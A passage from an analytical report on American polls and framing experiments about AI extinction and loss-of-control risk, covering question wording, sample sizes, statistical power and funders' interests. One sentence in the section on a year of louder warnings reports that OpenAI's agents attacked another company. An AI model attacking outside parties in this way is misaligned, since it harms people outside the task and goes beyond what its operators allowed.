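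People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Someone who dislikes alarmist campaigns may cite nuclear war because it seems a respectable objection, but would also reject a statement that didn't mention it. The sample was also unweighted, so the percentages are rough.

### What pollsters asked in autumn 2026

Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and amid new warnings from AI executives and researchers. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds that 15% considered the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% couldn't answer.

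Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports how concerned American adults are that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Around the same time, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk.

Two other polls focused on human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a September poll in which AP-NORC asked what the government's priorities for AI should be. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll that the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted late that month and released in October. The firm asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion.

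| What people judged | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico/Public First | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | Reuters/Ipsos | 62% said yes |
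| How much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette | 61% little or none |
| How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | AP-NORC | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Which is more concerning, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so | Quinnipiac University Poll | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
| Whether AI threatens workers | Reuters/Ipsos | 84% said yes |

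The Reuters/Ipsos results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also took present harms more seriously than existential risks. But a threat to workers is much milder than the end of humankind, so more people would agree that AI poses it even if they worried more about the end of humankind.

AP-NORC found no such gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about as many people wanted the government to protect the workforce as to keep AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately and could call both extremely important, so the result shows that loss of control and job loss both matter to most Americans, but not which they would prioritize.

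Quinnipiac asked people to choose between misuse by humans and autonomous AI, and many more chose misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and that even more worry about misuse. In the AI Impacts survey, arguments about people misusing AI also raised estimates more than arguments about hostile AI systems did.

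The choice also affects how to read Quinnipiac's 73%. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pandemic virus can truthfully say she is concerned about human survival. The 73% therefore includes people who have little fear of AI escaping control, so campaigners shouldn't cite it as support for a loss-of-control message in particular.

Much of the apparent reversal of opinion between the 2023 poll with the extinction item and the newer Bryson Gillette poll could come from Bryson Gillette's definition. In 2023, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, while 61% in the newer poll expect people to keep little or no control. Respondents in 2023 could have taken "powerful AI" to mean a very good chatbot, but Bryson Gillette's definition describes something that would outthink and outtalk almost everyone.

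### Why 9%, 63% and 73% answer different questions

A woman might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century but almost no chance of it happening within ten years. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, she would probably say that extinction within ten years was "not at all likely". Politico's respondents judged the size of a risk without a time limit, and she might well call a 5% chance of everyone dying a moderate risk, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. She might also tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned. With these answers, she would be counted in both the 63% and the 73% but not in the 9%.

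Opinion has also changed since 2023, but differences of this size appeared that spring between polls taken a few weeks apart, too short a time for opinion to change that much. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, without a time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Shortly afterwards, Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within the next 50 years, and 9% within the next ten.

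The gap between 63% and 73% may be mostly due to people who didn't answer. In the Politico poll, 15% gave no opinion, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving them out gives:

$$\frac{63}{85} \approx 74\% \qquad \frac{73}{98} \approx 74\%$$

The match is partly luck, since one poll measured risk and the other measured concern. It also depends on the assumption that people without an opinion would have divided like everyone else. Still, the way pollsters handle "don't know" could account for the whole 10 points. Politico's respondents answered online, while the Quinnipiac University Poll used live telephone interviewers in May 2026. If it did so again in September, people may have felt some pressure to give an answer.

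The same percentage in two polls can also reflect very different beliefs. In October 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous". Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, the same share that saw at least a moderate risk to humanity in the Politico poll. The question gave chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples, so someone who expected only blackmail would have to say yes.

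In a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Because the question was conditional, respondents who trusted companies to provide the safeguards could also agree. The result is reasonable evidence that people think safeguards are necessary, but it doesn't show how many expect the harm.

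People can also agree with almost any statement when a poll asks whether it is likely. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. In the survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task, so at least a quarter must have said both were likely. The two answers are consistent if AI will equal humans but never surpass them, but it seems more probable that many respondents hadn't thought about it much. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on this subject may record "pseudo-opinions", or answers that people make up on the spot.

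News reports also change the wording. Politico's question was about risk, but Common Dreams reported the result as fear, under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Interfax reported that more than half of Americans were sure AI could destroy humanity, although only 17% had chosen "almost certain".

### Pausing, slowing and stopping

The options offered matter just as much in questions about what to do. Politico asked respondents to choose between the position that AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, and the position that they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Respondents favored the pause by 48% to 31%, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know.

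Poll questions that don't offer slower AI development as an option leave people who want it without a good answer. Of the four options Quinnipiac offered, slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. The share who wanted to stop was larger in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because the option mentioned evaluating safety, which makes stopping sound temporary and gives a reason for it.

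AP-NORC asked only about speed, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. A respondent could hold both majority views by wanting slower progress on ordinary AI and none on superintelligence.

Campaigners for a halt can reasonably say that many Americans would accept one, but the 48% in the Politico poll overstates how many would choose a halt over a slowdown. Opponents who cite the CBS News poll to show that almost nobody wants to stop understate support, since three in ten chose Quinnipiac's conditional version of a halt.

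Safety rules are more popular than any kind of pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This question is a harder test of support than most because it mentions a drawback. In the Demand Progress poll a year earlier, 76% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. Another 12% were unsure, so the difference between the two polls may again come partly from people without an opinion.

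Support for a rule in a poll doesn't mean that people will base their vote on it. According to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to back a candidate who favored stricter guardrails. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that only 6% of 3,008 registered voters put AI among their top two issues in late May and early June. Seismic also found that people considered AI less important than most other problems.

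In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, one in 17 ranked AI as a top issue. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded, but voters who expected extinction were apparently hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a leading political issue.

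This is a problem for any campaign that hopes to make AI a voting issue just by convincing people that extinction is likely. Perhaps these voters think nobody can prevent it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to AP about its poll, mentioned *The Terminator* and said he couldn't do anything to control AI. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

### A year of louder warnings

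In autumn 2026, 62% of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future, about the same share as in August 2025. In between, company heads called for a slower pace, a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The share had room to rise, since about 38% did not already agree. If such news easily persuaded people that AI could escape control, more of them should have agreed by the second poll.

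Other questions gave similar results. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March 2026. In 2023, Rethink Priorities happened to ask about everyday worry in two polls, one before the extinction statement and one after it, in June. The share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%, and the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would have been more worried than a randomly chosen earlier one 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

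A flat trend may still hide a modest change. If Reuters and Ipsos had questioned 1,000 people each time (an invented number), the margin of error for the change would be:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 0.043$$

A real rise of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether people who already agreed became more worried.

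Trends can also differ between political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is the clearest sign of a long-term change in any of these polls. Liberals may have found the warnings more convincing, as they did in Engagious' first round, or they may have reacted to President Trump's dismissal of the warnings. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

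Neither the flat trend nor the rise among liberals can show what effect the warnings had, because everyone lived through the same year and there is no control group. The warnings also grew louder partly because AI was becoming more capable and had caused a serious incident, and people could have reacted to those facts even without the warnings. If the warnings raised agreement by five points and reassurances from politicians lowered it by five, the poll would show no change. Agreement could also have held steady only because the new warnings replaced earlier ones that people had forgotten.

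With a panel survey, researchers could question the same people repeatedly and compare those who had heard a particular warning with those who hadn't. This would be an improvement, but people who follow AI news differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their opinions.

Poll trends offer slight evidence against the distraction hypothesis. Common Dreams, citing an AP poll from September 2026, reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Concern about a present harm grew in the party most liberals support during a year of prominent extinction warnings, whereas a simple version of the hypothesis predicts that it would fall. But Democrats may just have come to dislike AI, and their environmental concern might have grown even faster without the warnings.

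### People who see more risk and people who want more rules

In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities tested whether people who fear AI more also want more regulation, as supporters of extinction framing often assume. After adjusting for demographics and other attitudes to AI, it found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more supportive of a pause. They tended to be more supportive of a federal regulator too, but that association was not robust.

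A general expectation that AI would do more harm than good predicted people's other answers better than a belief in extinction did. It was associated with support for both policies and had a stronger association with everyday worry. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find job loss easier to picture than extinction, or that the question about harm captures every complaint people have about AI.

The Politico poll shows a similar pattern between groups of voters. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 58% wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, the figures were 60% and 44%. Party loyalty could explain both gaps. Harris voters may be more willing to regulate any industry, and may have become more worried about AI because Trump promotes it.

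The evidence is even weaker when a poll only reports that many people see a risk and many want regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that Americans were pessimistic about AI's impact and that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. Its tables for June and July, based on 1,320 adults, divide the answers by party, age and use of AI. They don't compare people who see a high risk with people who see a low one, so they don't show whether the pessimists are the ones who want more rules.

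The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, has the same limitation when only its totals are compared. In 2023, the share of respondents who called AI safety one of the world's most important issues was 24.5 percentage points higher than the share who thought AI likely to cause extinction. If the same people answered both items, at least 24.5% called safety a top issue without thinking extinction likely, so their concern must rest on something else.

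Even a strong correlation between fear of extinction and support for regulation wouldn't show that raising the fear raises the support. People who are cautious about all new technology could be more likely to hold both views, even if belief in the risk had no effect on anyone's policy views.

| Invented group of 100 people | See an extinction risk | Support regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 90% of those who see a risk and 90% of those who don't |
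| Relaxed | 20 | 60% of those who see a risk and 60% of those who don't |

Of the 80 people who see a risk, 54 cautious and 12 relaxed people support regulation, or 83%. Of the 120 who don't, 36 cautious and 48 relaxed people support it, or 70%. A pollster would find a gap of about 13 points between believers and doubters, even though persuading a doubter that the risk is real wouldn't change their support for regulation. Adjusting for caution would remove the gap, but only if the pollster had measured it. Roniger's experiment avoids this problem because she chose at random who read about existential risk.

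## What the studies have in common and what they cannot show

The table covers the main studies that tested messages about AI, leaving out opinion polls.

| Study | Framings compared | Design | Sample | Outcome | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential, present harms, benefits | Randomized, with control group | 10,800, US and UK | Perceived capability, likelihood, impact | Catastrophe seemed more possible; no consistent fall for present harms |
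| Roniger | Existential risk told with fear, hope or both | Randomized, with control group | 1,200, US | Perceived risk, policy support | Support for a regulator rose |
| Battiston and colleagues | Economic costs, benefits or both | Randomized, with control group | 11,418, US, Germany and Italy | Demand for intervention, petitions | Costs raised demand for intervention |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental costs or benefits | Randomized, with control group | 2,142, US | Beliefs, policy support | Costs raised support for rules slightly |
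| Menon and Zhang | Job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Randomized, with control group | 2,440, US | Worry, policy support | Worry rose modestly; policy views barely changed |
| Social Change Lab | Environment, jobs, relationships, extinction | Randomized, no control result | 3,467, UK | Willingness to act | Environment highest of the four, extinction lowest |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes, including existential risk | Ranking | 1,063, US | Most and least compelling message | Jobs first, existential risk last |
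| AI Impacts | Ten arguments for existential risk | Before and after | About 570, US | Estimated likelihood | Slight rise; a fall with counterarguments |
| Existential Risk Observatory | News items on extinction, uncontrollable AI and a pause | Before and after | 850, US and Netherlands | Extinction estimate, support for a pause | Both rose |
| Soares and Kestin | One talk on extinction | Before and after | 89, Harvard audience | Estimated likelihood | Rose |
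| Wilson | Four texts on catastrophic risk | Questions afterwards only | 100 | Self-reported change in concern | Most reported an increase |
| Engagious | Company heads' warnings, then a real incident | Two rounds of dial groups | US liberals and conservatives, number not published | Dial readings | Second script went better |
| Campaign for AI Safety | Phrases such as "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" | Not published | Not published | Concern, agreement | Both phrases caused more concern but won less agreement than "godlike AI" |

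Researchers have tested fairly well how an existential message compares with no message, and how a hopeful account of AI compares with a gloomy one. They have rarely compared existential risk with present harms. The British trial and the American ranking did, but neither shows whether the message that did worse had any effect.

Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. Without running a new survey, anyone could use these to compare the existential and present-harm groups directly, or to check whether the headlines changed how many people signed the petition.

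There is much less evidence comparing extinction framings with loss-of-control framings. Most studies that mention either risk combine the two. The Campaign for AI Safety tested separate phrases but published no figures, and the two *Time* articles that the Existential Risk Observatory tested had different authors and only about 50 readers each.

### How many people a fair test needs

A direct comparison of an extinction message with a loss-of-control message would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. With groups that size, a true difference of 0.1 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, and about 80% of estimates would be, because that share falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference.

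With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is therefore:

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a comparison between two of each study's messages, assuming equal groups.

| Study | People per group | Smallest difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 2,850 | 0.07 |
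| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | 1,200 | 0.11 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Studies 1 and 2 | 750 | 0.14 |
| Menon and Zhang | 610 | 0.16 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 430 | 0.19 |
| Roniger | 300 | 0.23 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 50 | 0.56 |
| AI Impacts | 45 | 0.59 |
| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 |

Only the experiment by Battiston and colleagues exceeds 1,570, and it had no message about extinction or loss of control. The last three studies measured changes in people's views, so their figures are in standard deviations of those changes, which are often smaller than the standard deviations of the answers themselves. This makes the two before-and-after studies somewhat more sensitive than they look, but they are still far too small to rank messages whose effects differ only slightly.

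The target of 1,570 also assumes a single outcome. If the researchers tested five outcomes and used a Bonferroni correction, they would need about 2,340 people per group.

### Why one message can't stand for a framing

Even a very large experiment can mislead if it uses only one message per framing. For example, an extinction article by a famous campaigner and a paragraph on loss of control from a government report differ in author, tone, length and vividness as well as in the danger they describe. If the article persuades more people, any of these differences could be the reason.

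The best evidence on how much messages vary comes from elections. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. In each experiment, some participants watched one of several video ads for a Democrat or against a Republican, while a placebo group watched a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving.

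The average ad shifted support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and other lower-level races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing the variation due to chance, Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the average effect, so ads that were 50% better or worse than average were common.

AI messages may not vary to the same degree, but the ratio is a reasonable starting point. If the average warning raises support for regulation by 0.1 standard deviations, the true effects of different warnings would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Two extinction messages picked at random would typically differ by about 0.07 (√2 × 0.05). A gap of that size between one extinction message and one loss-of-control message would be very weak evidence that the framings themselves differ in effect.

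The remedy is to write many messages for each framing and give each participant one of them at random. With *k* messages and *n* people per framing, the standard error of the difference between the framings is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05^2}{k} + \frac{2}{n}}$$

Adding respondents reduces the error from sampling people, but not the error from using only a few messages to represent each framing. With three messages per framing, the second kind of error alone gives a standard error of about 0.041. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% power requires a standard error of 0.036 or less, so a study with three messages per framing can't achieve that power by adding respondents.

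| Messages per framing | People needed per framing |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 7,260 |
| 10 | 2,580 |
| 20 | 1,950 |

With 20 messages, fewer than 100 people would read each one, which is too few to judge any single message but enough to compare the two framings on average. Practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that testing an ad costs about $2.50 per respondent. At that price, two framings and a control group of 1,950 people each would cost less than $15,000, about as much as producing one campaign video.

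Researchers could do better still by writing messages in pairs that differ only in the ending, so that any differences in vividness between pairs affect both framings equally.

None of the AI studies comes close to this. Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines of each kind, which helps to average out the quirks of any one headline, but everyone in a group read all five. Trippenbach and colleagues tested three messages per theme and found that the messages about children were the most consistent. They acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

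Swayable is skeptical of ranking topics at all. Its *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* gives the average performance of ads on each issue, but warns that these averages mostly reflect the quality of the messages campaigns happened to test. The best ads persuaded people whatever the topic. Swayable makes money by testing individual ads, so it has an incentive to say this, but the warning is consistent with the archive.

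Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether general rules could replace testing. Research assistants coded the ads for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a statistically significant association between a feature and ads' effects in the same direction in every election for which the researchers had data. Ads that viewers might find "pushy" made candidates more popular in both sets of 2020 races, but did not consistently win votes. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in ads' effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

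Voters judge each message against the news and the other messages they have heard, and both have changed a great deal since Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in early 2024. AI campaigners should therefore be wary of rules such as "start with jobs" or "use a trusted scientist", even when a good experiment supports them.

### After the survey ends

Nearly all the results in the first table are answers that people gave minutes after seeing a message. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that most framing research has the same limitation, although policy debates go on for months or years.

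Participants also usually see a message without an opposing one. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing messages about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. A message's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed the effect of framing but did not eliminate it. The effect of counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey suggests that opposing messages also change how people respond to warnings about AI.

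The effect of a message also depends on its timing. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that opposing messages tended to cancel each other out when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the information were more likely to keep their first opinion.

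A test that ends right after an extinction warning gives the warning an advantage, because outside the study people may later hear an opposing message, such as a company's promise of cures for cancer. It also favors messages with a strong immediate effect over those that people remember. A vivid story about extinction might be more persuasive than a plain one about job loss on the day but less persuasive a month later, or the reverse. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether some messages' effects last longer than others'.

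To find out whether a framing's effect lasts and survives an opposing message, researchers could question participants again after two weeks and show a randomly chosen half of them an opposing message in between. If 30% of people didn't return, a study that needed 1,570 participants per group would have to start with about 2,240 per group. Testing how the opposing message changes the effect of each framing would require even more participants.

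Effects are also likely to be much smaller in a real campaign than in a survey. Hewitt and colleagues had to assume a conversion factor for their simulations, which they based on an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote gained. This implied that survey effects were about 100 times larger than effects in the field, so a rise of 1.5 points in a survey would become about 0.015 points. The simulations also assumed that every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion, so that the best ad in a survey is also the best on television. Hewitt and colleagues say they know of no test of this assumption.

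There is some indirect support for the idea that survey rankings of messages hold outside surveys. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. This shows that a ranking can be stable across surveys, which is useful for campaigns, but it doesn't show that the ranking holds when viewers can look away.

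Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in American general elections almost always fails to persuade a meaningful number of voters. But those voters know which party each candidate belongs to. Many people have thought less about AI, so their opinions may be easier to change and to change back.

### What paid respondents can reveal

Demand effects are probably not a serious problem for the randomized experiments. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. They told some participants what the researchers expected to find, and this did not change the results on average. In some versions they also paid participants to answer as the researchers hoped, which occasionally had an effect but made no detectable difference across all the experiments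 combined.

Participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the message, so they cannot easily work out what the researchers are comparing, and those who do may not care. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) also concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

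Mummolo and Peterson's evidence is less reassuring for the before-and-after tests. Asking the same question twice makes a study's purpose easier to guess, and they did not test that situation.

*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses an argument by the researcher Gaurav Sood that demand effects are hard to find because participants barely read the instructions. If he is right, they may barely read the messages either, and the experiments would underestimate the effect on people who do. Suppose a fifth of participants skip the text. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on readers would then appear as 0.08, and researchers would need 2,450 people per group instead of 1,570 to detect it. To address this, Hewitt and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check before seeing an ad. Excluding people who fail a check after the message is riskier,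 because the message may affect who passes.

Many of the AI studies used paid online panels. Random assignment makes the comparison between messages fair within these samples, but people who take surveys regularly may react differently from everyone else. Earlier research cited by Mummolo and Peterson found smaller treatment effects among experienced participants than among new ones. On the other hand, payment gives people a reason to sit through a warning they would otherwise scroll past.

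Ceiling effects also make it hard to detect whether a message persuades people. Quinnipiac's poll found 86% support for independent safety standards. A message that won over one in ten of the remaining 14% would raise support by only 1.4 points, and researchers would need more than 9,000 people per group to detect that change reliably. If support had started at 50%, an equally persuasive message would have raised it by 5 points, and about 1,570 people per group would have been enough. Finding no effect on support for a very popular rule is therefore only weak evidence that the message doesn't work. Questions about less popular rules, or about how much delay or expense people would accept, leave more room for change.

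Messages have plenty of room to increase action, but action is so rare that an increase is hard to detect. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition in the study by Battiston and colleagues. To detect an increase from 3% to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group. Most of the studies in the table would probably miss such an increase, even though it would give a campaign a third more signatures. Willingness to sign is much easier to study, but a message could increase it without producing any more signatures.

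### Who ran the studies and what they want

Academics ran several of the largest experiments, including those by Hoes and Gilardi, Battiston and colleagues, and Brodeur and colleagues, but much of the remaining evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the results.

| Organization or author | Interest |
|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Campaigns for public awareness of existential risk |
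| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Works on the dangers of advanced AI and evaluated a talk about his own book |
| Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations | Staff want the public to push for rules on catastrophic risk |
| Campaign for AI Safety | Wanted a moratorium on advanced AI |
| AI Impacts | Researches the future of AI, including its risks |
| Social Change Lab | Studies social movements and sought funding for research on mobilizing people about AI |
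| Engagious | Sells message research |

Campaign groups have often found support for the approach they already favored. The Observatory wanted to spread warnings about existential risk and found that they raise awareness. Engagious started with a preferred order for its script and ended up recommending that order, with a real incident added. Trippenbach and colleagues first used psychology and Seismic's June 2025 survey to argue that campaigns should emphasize everyday harms, then presented the October ranking as validation.

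An organization may favor a message because it has good evidence that the message works, so its preference doesn't make its findings wrong. But the people who run a test also choose the messages, the outcome and the comparison, and can easily write better messages for the side they believe in. Trippenbach and colleagues had little obvious reason to want the existential-risk message to fail, but they did have a strategy to defend.

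Some groups published results that didn't suit them. AI Impacts reported that its arguments initially made people less worried, and the Campaign for AI Safety admitted that none of its alternatives clearly beat "godlike AI".

Campaigners' own reactions are also a poor guide to how other people will respond. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who work on AI safety are unusual because warnings about extinction moved them to act, and that they may expect everyone else to react the same way. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for their paper, which recommends a different message.

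Some of the election archive's eight authors also have a stake in its results. Four declare a financial interest in Swayable, and two others founded an organization that does opinion research. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budgets on testing ads, a service Swayable sells. But the academic authors analyzed the data independently and had permission to publish whatever they found.

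The archive also includes every candidate ad experiment on the platform that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures or keep their best results to themselves. The AI studies lack this advantage, and nobody knows how many tests of AI messages remain unpublished. Campaign groups could fix this by registering each test before it begins and releasing the messages, group sizes and results afterwards, whatever the outcome.
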